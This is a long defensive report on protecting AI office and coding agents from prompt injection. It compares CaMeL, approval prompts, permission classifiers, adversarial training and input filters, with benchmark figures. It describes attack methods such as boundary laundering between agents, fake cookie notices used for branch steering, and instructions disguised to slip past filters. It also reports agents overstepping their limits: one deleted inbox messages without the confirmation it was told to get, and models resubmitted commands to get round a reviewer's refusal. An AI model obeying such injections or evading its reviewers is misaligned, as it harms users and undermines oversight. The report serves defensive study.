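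Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes type-directed privilege separation, in which the model that reads untrusted text may pass on only approved types of structured data, with no free text, much as Alhindi's parser passed on four fields from each invoice. Red Hat warns that developers have to design these types for each application, and that the acting model can perform worse because it lacks the surrounding text. An attacker can still waste the reading model's time and tokens.

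Picking the simplest pattern that can do the job seems sensible, because there is less to get wrong. A customer-service bot that only sends people to the right settings page can use an action selector, which needs no labels or quarantined model.

### What the guarantees depend on

With CaMeL, untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, and no tool call goes ahead unless the policy allows it. This is much stronger than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's wording is. It does depend on several assumptions:

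- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain nothing hostile. If Dana pastes part of a supplier's email into a request, the planner reads it as Dana's own words.
- The labels are correct, and the policies forbid what the company wants to prevent.
- Every action goes through the interpreter. A tool that sends data by some other route escapes the checks.
- The interpreter tracks labels without mistakes.

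Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet the last condition. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag doesn't change and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals private information. The interpreter would then let the program send the flag to anyone. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text could make the result count as trusted.

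A third gap arises when a program fails and CaMeL asks the planner for a new one, in a loop that runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on private data, so repeated failures can leak that data one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leakage, but with no formal guarantee.

The risk from these gaps is limited because the attacker can't write the program and has to rely on the planner happening to write one with the right flaw. The gaps still matter to anyone who buys such a system for its guarantee. Garby and colleagues' Randori avoids the retry problem by refining its program on artificial data until it works, and only then running it on real data. They also proved in Lean, a proof checker, that their language keeps private data out of public outputs, provided the developer labels the data correctly and puts the right checks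 on the tools.

FIDES provides a narrower guarantee. It restricts direct flows of private data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the assistant books a meeting room only when a confidential deal has closed, anyone who can see the booking can infer that the deal has closed. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because a stricter rule would block nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private.

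Neither system guarantees that an answer is true. A hostile email can make the quarantined model leave out an urgent message, return an empty summary or mislead Dana about a supplier's bank details, even if the plan stays intact and no private data leaves the company. Costa and colleagues point out that a policy could require trusted arguments as well as trusted decisions. But Dana could then never forward a colleague a summary of outside email, because the summary is untrusted.

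### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outsider.

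The coordinator followed its program and inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent without reading the planted instruction. Agents trust the requests they receive, so the messaging agent's planner treated the instruction as part of its request and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text became trusted when it crossed from one agent to another.

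Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the receiving planner gets only the names of the stored values. To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked cases for each model. They left CaMeL's policies off, so the results reflect only the effect of keeping untrusted text away from the planners.

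| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual protection used boundary laundering. The newest models resisted nearly all these attacks unaided, so the benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL would add. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance, and that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

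They also measured utility on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. With Multi-CaMeL, the drop for those two models was less than one point larger. Newer models therefore seem to handle planning in advance better, at least when no policies block their actions.

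Most of the remaining failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In some others, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution. Developers also had to document the exact format of each tool's results, because the planner writes code to process them before it receives any.

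### Agents that work through a screen

Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because they normally check the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A quarantined vision model identifies which case applies from the screen. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest models without such protection.

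An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the program reached its step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

CaMeL's policies are of little use here. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might dismiss a notice or buy a product. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first. Attackers could get around both by changing the page's code or by altering an advertisement's pixels to make the vision model give a plausible but wrong answer.

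*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a successor called COBRA, which combines five candidate plans into a single program with more fallbacks. With GPT-5 as the planner and a small vision model, it completed 133 of 361 tasks (36.8 per cent) on a version of OSWorld, compared with 23.5 per cent for the small model alone. A task counted as complete if any of up to five attempts succeeded. The figure therefore overstates the agent's practical usefulness, because a real user would have to recognise the successful attempt and deal with any effects of the failed ones.

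All these results come from benchmarks, and I found no account of CaMeL or FIDES running in a commercial product. Chrome's agent, though, uses the same separation for the narrow decision of which websites are relevant to a task.

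## Requiring human approval for actions

When CaMeL's policy blocks the contract because the address came from an email, Dana can still approve the message. In an approval step, software holds a tool call until a person allows it. This can stop an injected action that every automatic rule permits, but only if the person notices that something is wrong. In the largest test so far, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers rejected a dangerous command when it appeared in an approval prompt.

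### What an approval step can stop

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found human approval of actions in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it reviewed.

Human approval only helps with actions that software can hold back. A user can stop the assistant from sending a contract, but a false statement about a supplier's bank details reaches the user before there is anything to approve. Reading the assistant's answer is a weak check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised the agents that 303 people were using for tasks. Only 8.6 per cent spotted anything odd when their sole protection was a notice at the start, and 25 per cent did when an alert interrupted them.

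The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to wait. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. An enforced pause can still fail if injected content misleads the person who approves, or acts through a tool that the person has already approved.

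### What the person has to see

The approval prompt should take the action, the recipient and the data from the tool call itself, because an injected instruction may have influenced the model's description of the call. "Send the contract to the supplier?" reads the same whether the address belongs to the supplier or an attacker. The approver needs to see the full address, where it came from, whether the company has used it before, and which file is attached. If any of this changes after approval, the software should request approval again.

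A person asked to approve an exact command may still not understand what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a command to run a script may look routine, but the script could do anything.

Sometimes the problem lies in the steps that led to an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

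Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions the user had forbidden.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
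| The same facts, arranged to explain the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions, although they had good reason to be suspicious because half of their requests were bad.

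A better display can also give people false confidence. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### How often people approve by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code prompts, and the company's August 2026 post puts the figure at 97 per cent. These figures alone don't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

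The test with 1,053 people is better evidence because it had a right answer. Partway through a coding task, each tester saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which they should have rejected. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose because the code wasn't their own, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the prompts. Neither point easily explains the decline over a session, although some of it could arise because people who click through quickly reach more prompts.

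People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully. Another 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a reason to reserve approval requests for actions like these.

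Some users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic.

Yan studied 113 adults from outside the software industry, a group closer to Dana. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model allowed eight safe actions and referred the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The session may have been too short to cause much fatigue in either group.

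A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked just 39.6 per cent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the actions was buying $12 travel insurance, but approving an injected request to send out a contract would not be.

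### Asking less often

An agent can instead ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo or affects somebody else. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that requests approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as typing sensitive information into a website, but not for an ordinary search. A model decides which actions need approval and is instructed to ask when unsure. An operator can avoid relying on a model for this decision by listing the tools and arguments that always need approval.

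Restricting what an agent can access also reduces how often it needs to ask for approval. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

Users can instead approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans over taste, but they evidently read them. If Dana approves a plan before the assistant opens any email, no email can have influenced it. The software must then prevent the assistant from departing from the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

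A plan can't show values that aren't known yet. Dana might approve "send the latest contract to the address in the supplier's last email" without ever seeing the address. The message would still need its own approval prompt just before it goes out.

### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools return, so hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews them. After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

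Wang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That claim is harder to defend now, because in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the classifiers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and reports miss rates far higher than Anthropic's own figures.

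| Test | Bad actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
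| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Small samples explain some of the gap. With 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent. But the main reason is probably that Yang and colleagues used deliberately vague requests. A user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules, the classifiers missed only 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions and blocked 2 to 3 per cent of legitimate ones.

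In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A company that uses such a classifier should therefore state what the agent may access or change and who may receive the results.

None of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test came from an injection. Anthropic commissioned a test with injections, in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is more informative, because 19 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without automatic review and 6 per cent succeeded with it. However, Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's product, and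 OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

Having a person check everything the classifier allows would have added little protection in the test with paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people rejected only six of those it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People might do better if they saw only a few requests, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

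### Which of the office assistant's actions to gate

Suppose Dana's assistant makes 120 tool calls and gives 20 answers on a typical day. The company could divide them like this.

| Action | Times a day | Ask Dana? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or read mail and files | 60 | No | Nothing leaves the assistant |
| Fetch a web page | 40 | No | Using stored copies closes this path without a prompt |
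| Send mail to a colleague | 10 | No | The company can usually correct a mistake |
| Send mail outside the company | 4 | Yes | Nobody can recall the message |
| Add a calendar entry without guests | 5 | No | Dana can delete it |
| Invite an outside guest | 1 | Yes | The invitation can carry private text |
| Show an answer | 20 | No | Dana would have to read it in order to approve it |

That makes five requests a day. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, Dana would spend under three minutes on them, even with the most informative prompt. Approving all 120 tool calls with the briefest prompt would take her about 33 minutes, and more than half of the forbidden actions in the study got through with that prompt.

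Emails to colleagues remain a risk. If the finance team pays invoices based on an email, messages to finance should need approval too.

Five requests a day is still about 1,250 a year, nearly all of them genuine, so Dana could easily fall into the habit of approving them. The company could skip the approval request when a recipient is already recorded as allowed to read the attached file. If that covered three of the four outside messages, Dana would see two requests a day, and an unfamiliar address would stand out more.

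### A last check, or a way to shift blame

Wang and colleagues argue that human judgement is necessary because requests are often vague and only the user knows what they meant. They add that a model guarding another model is itself open to attack. A human approver can also settle cases that software can't. For example, a forged bill and a genuine one may carry the same label, but the user may know that the supplier never sends bills mid-month.

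The case against requiring approval is that it gives people a job they do badly and then holds them responsible for the result. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring they are worst at. It also cites Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms works as a rubber stamp in practice. Anthropic also acknowledges that permission prompts place the burden of review on users.

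After an incident, a record that the user clicked "approve" can make a design fault look like the user's mistake. Grafana Labs defended its assistant partly by arguing that a user would have had to ignore the assistant's warnings. That may be true, but a vendor can expect some users to ignore warnings.

An approval request is fair to the employee reviewing it only if the screen shows enough information to tell a bad request from a good one and the employee has time to read it. If most employees would approve a bad request anyway, the company should treat the action as unprotected and restrict it in software.

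## Training models to resist injections and filtering their inputs

A hostile email can mislead Dana about a supplier's bank details even after her company has limited the assistant's tools and added approval prompts, because the assistant doesn't need permission to answer her. To prevent this, either the model has to ignore the email or a filter has to catch it first. Both defences make an injection less likely to work, but they don't limit the damage if one does.

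Developers have made models much more resistant to prompt injection in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that used attacks from the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0 per cent of the time and against the newer GPT-6 Astra 8.5 per cent of the time.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers rank the kinds of text in a context, usually with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then tool results. They can train a model to respect the ranking in four steps:

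1. Write conversations in which lower-ranked text asks for something.
2. Label each request by whether it conflicts with higher-ranked instructions.
3. Reward the model for following compatible requests and ignoring conflicting ones.
4. Mix in ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything unusual.

Red Hat reports that, in research, this method improved results by 10 to 63 per cent over the baseline, depending on the benchmark. But the retrained models still succeeded only about 72 to 95 per cent of the time. Current models do far better, and GPT-6 Astra scores 99.99 per cent on OpenAI's own tests of instruction ranking. Those tests cover users who try to override the operator, which is a different problem from instructions injected through a stranger's email.

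Red Hat's other objection still applies. The model's developer fixes the ranking during training, but the people who build an application know which of its sources deserve trust. Dana's assistant receives both the company's staff directory and a random web page as tool results, so both get the same rank.

### Marking untrusted text

A ranking only helps if the model can tell which rank each piece of text has. Role tags at the start and end of a passage are a weak signal, as Ye and colleagues found, so some methods mark the whole passage.

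Spotlighting does this without retraining the model. The software picks a marker that an attacker can't predict and inserts it between the words of every retrieved document. The prompt includes an instruction to treat text containing the marker as data. Chrome's agent uses spotlighting, according to Parker's account of its design. The technique uses some extra tokens, and it still relies on the model following the instruction.

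Instructional segment embedding marks each type of text inside the model. It teaches the model to distinguish the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens from system instructions, user instructions, data and output. Red Hat puts the improvement at a modest 15 to 18 per cent over the baseline.

A newer method called ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount. In a quarter turn, the model takes the numbers in pairs and changes each pair like this:

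(x, y) → (−y, x)

The old and new pairs are at right angles, because x(−y) + yx = 0. Every token therefore has two distinct forms, one for instructions and one for data. The rotation preserves the angles between data tokens, and so the relationships between their meanings. ASIDE adds no parameters. It also answers Red Hat's objection to ranking, because the application chooses which text to rotate.

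ASIDE is a step towards the parameterised prompts that Willison once hoped for. But a database engine can't execute a value in a parameterised query, whereas a model has to be fine-tuned not to follow rotated text and may learn this imperfectly. Operators also can't add ASIDE to a closed model, because only the developer controls how tokens enter it.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers also fine-tune models directly on injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the most ambitious published version, in which one model learns to attack while others learn to resist.

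1. OpenAI builds simulated tasks and defines what the attacker controls in each, such as the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. The attacking model, GPT-Red, writes an injection, observes the response and revises it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The defending models earn one when they resist and also finish the original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.
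5. Once GPT-Red is trained, OpenAI uses it to generate injections for training the models it sells.

Without the reward for finishing the task, the defender could learn to resist every attack by refusing every request. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities, but it gives no scores for this.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item and cancel another customer's order.

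The training cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections to only 0.05 per cent. But an attacker would choose the class of direct attack that works best, and one class may work far more often than that average. An early version of GPT-Red discovered it, and it worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%", which could be as much as 200 times the average.

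Indirect injections, which matter more for an assistant that reads mail, also succeeded more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 75 times the direct rate. The indirect rate fell to 0.21 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with the same approach.

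A model's failure rate can differ greatly between settings. In another OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task came across a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 52 per cent of runs, which could not have been predicted from the earlier figure of 3.77 per cent. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent does not show how often it happens in everyday use.

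Google uses adversarial training too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

### What developers report for their models

Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, covers Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a coding test of Claude Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Gray Swan results for Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser test of the same model. The table also includes OpenAI's figures and covers only indirect injection. "Safeguards" are extra protections around the model, such as filters.

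| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Not given | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Not given | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 | Not given | 0.41% |
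| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | Not given | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Not given | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's attacks | Average per attempt | Not given | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because even the two Gray Swan tests gave different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts in Anthropic's results and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than GPT-6 Astra, since the gap between their scores of 2.0 and 8.5 per cent is proportionally much larger than the gap between Sol's two scores. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison relies on only one shared model.

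The number of attempts changes the picture even for a single model. If Opus 5 had the same 0.2 per cent chance of failing on every attempt, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3.0 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.030

The measured rate was 2.0 per cent, lower than expected, which suggests that successful injections cluster in a few scenarios where the model is weak. If so, operators whose systems resemble those scenarios will see a rate well above the average.

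In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 63 times as often without safeguards as with them, so a company that builds its own browser agent should check whether it gets the safeguards or only the model. Safeguards made a much smaller difference to Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts. The two tests differed in both surface and number of attempts, so it's unclear which mattered more. The Opus 4.6 result may also rest on only 14 scenarios, since its two rates after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14.

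Opus 5's score of zero comes from 129 browser scenarios. By the same rule that applies to clean samples of web pages, zero failures in 129 random cases would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and test scenarios aren't a random sample of what an attacker will try. The result is still remarkable, and it makes the figure of about 1 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5's browser agent in November 2025 out of date.

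Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have come out since these tests. Older scores are a weak guide to them because resistance can fall between releases. On one OpenAI test of known attacks, the score dropped from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means about 18 times as many failures. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI observed regressions in those models' resistance to jailbreaks, though that doesn't establish that their resistance to injections fell.

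Google discloses less. According to VentureBeat's comparison of the developers, Google claimed increased resistance but had published no injection success rate. An operator planning to use Gemini 4 would need that rate or its own test results. It would need the same for any upgrade, because attackers will target the version in use.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

An operator can also put a classifier between the model and untrusted text. When Dana's assistant fetches an email, the software first sends it to the classifier, which scores how likely the email is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the software can remove the email, warn the model or restrict what the assistant may do next.

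A classifier that screens inputs for injections has to look for text that tries to instruct an AI system, because the request itself may be harmless. It can still miss an injection that appears to address a person, which is how EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter.

Red Hat points out that a filter also has to be fast, so operators tend to use a smaller model than the one it protects. An attacker can then disguise an instruction so that the filter can't interpret it but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model avoids this problem, but makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares these filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites but don't repair the underlying fault.

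An output classifier examines the model's answer or proposed tool call before it takes effect. It can look for signs of damage that don't depend on how the attacker worded the injection, such as an unfamiliar web address or private data in an outgoing message. But many legitimate messages also contain private data, so the classifier would have trouble distinguishing a contract sent to a thief from one sent to a supplier.

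### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of injections and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean inputs. Whether its alerts are worth reading depends mainly on how many inputs contain injections. If d is the share of injections it catches, f is its false-alarm rate and p is the share of inputs with an injection, then

share of alerts that are right = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

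The table applies this to the roughly 1 per cent of prompts that Check Point's products flagged, the one message in 10,000 assumed earlier for Dana's assistant, and the 8 per million found in the Common Crawl search.

| Share of inputs with an injection | Injections caught, per million inputs | False alarms, per million inputs | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |
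| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 8 in a million | 8 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,260 |

For half the alerts to be right at the web rate, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm per 126,000 clean pages.

Dana's assistant reads 50,000 messages a month, so its classifier would flag about five real injections and 500 harmless messages. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take someone about 17 hours a month. If the software deleted flagged messages instead, the assistant would miss the 500 harmless messages, some of them urgent.

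A slower second classifier could check only what the first one flags. If it had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, it would still flag nearly all the real injections and cut the false alarms from 500 to five. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, a newsletter about prompt injection could easily trigger false alarms from both.

The company can also make false alarms less disruptive. After an alert, the software could let the assistant summarise the message but block it from sending mail or searching files until the next session. A false alarm would then only slightly inconvenience Dana, while a real injection would be of little use to the attacker. Claude Code takes a lighter approach, adding a warning to the agent's context when a tool result looks suspicious, but this works only if the agent heeds the warning.

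### A second model that reviews proposed actions

Chrome's User Alignment Critic judges what an agent is about to do instead of what it has read. Parker describes the critic as a separate Gemini model that works like this:

1. The planning model reads the web page and proposes an action.
2. Chrome gives the critic the user's goal and basic information about the action, but not the page's content.
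3. The critic decides whether the action serves the goal, and can veto it.
4. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

The critic doesn't read the page, so hostile text there can't reach it directly. Claude Code's auto mode hides tool results from its classifier for the same reason. The critic's task is also simpler than the planner's because it only has to approve or reject.

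But a critic that can't see the page can't check facts that come from it. If Dana asked a browser agent to pay an invoice on a supplier's site, the critic could check that the payment matched her request, but not whether an attacker had changed the account number. The dual-model design had the same gap, which CaMeL closed with labels and fixed policies. Parker doesn't report how many attacks the critic stops.

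Agents must also be unable to get round a reviewer's refusal. OpenAI tested how its models respond just after Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, refuses a command. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command. In 0.3 per cent, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the refusal and count repeated requests so that an agent can't keep asking until the reviewer makes a mistake.

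### Why error monitoring misses a successful injection

RockCyber pointed out that most monitoring systems count errors, retries, crashes and badly formed output, and that a successful injection may cause none of these.

If an email got Dana's AI assistant to send a contract to an outsider during the morning summary, the monitoring system would record no errors, because every component would have worked normally. A confidence score for the model's output wouldn't help either, because the score may be high even when the model is following the email's instructions.

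Monitoring is more likely to catch an injection if it compares the model's actions with the user's request. Dana asked for a summary and some calendar entries, so a file search and an outgoing message are out of place. This comparison requires a log that links each tool call to the user's request and to the content the model had read by then.

Privilege boundaries also improve monitoring, because some successful injections then cause errors. If the mail server refuses messages to unknown addresses, an attempt to email stolen data leaves a refusal in the log. Legitimate tasks also cause refusals, as in Alhindi's experiment, but a refused message to an unknown address when the user asked for a summary deserves more attention than a suspicious sentence in a newsletter.

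### Google Workspace's layers

In 2025, Google described how it combines most of these methods in Workspace, its office suite, where Gemini reads users' email and documents. Classifiers look for hostile instructions in retrieved content, and added text reminds the model to stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and outside images from answers, asks users to confirm certain actions, and notifies them when it has blocked an attack. Google also trains Gemini to ignore injected instructions.

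Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google keeps these layers up to date:

1. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers paid through its bounty programme, and public reports.
2. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and record it in a central catalogue.
3. A system called Simula generates variations of each attack.
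4. Engineers retrain the classifiers on some of the variations and test them on the rest. They also revise the instructions given to any language model that acts as a filter.
5. Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with a defence switched off and then on, to measure what it adds.

Retraining takes time, so a central policy engine handles urgent cases. Staff can change its settings to block a known pattern of text or restrict how the assistant combines tools. Restricting tool combinations is a much stronger defence because it works however the attacker words the injection, while rewording is enough to get past a text pattern.

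Testing with each defence switched on and then off is good practice, and smaller operators can copy it. But the test attacks are variations on attacks that Google already knows, so a defence that scores well against them may still fail against a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that training has reduced attack success without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each defence contributes.

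### How far to rely on these defences

The case for using them is strong. Most injections on the web are crude, and current models ignore nearly all crude attacks. Training comes with the model at no extra cost to the operator, and OpenAI and Google both report no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It also helps where permissions can't, as with a false statement in an answer or a payment that the user's task requires.

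Even a modest improvement can matter for untargeted attacks. If Dana's assistant obeyed 0.1 per cent of injections instead of 1 per cent, it would obey one about every 17 years instead of every 20 months.

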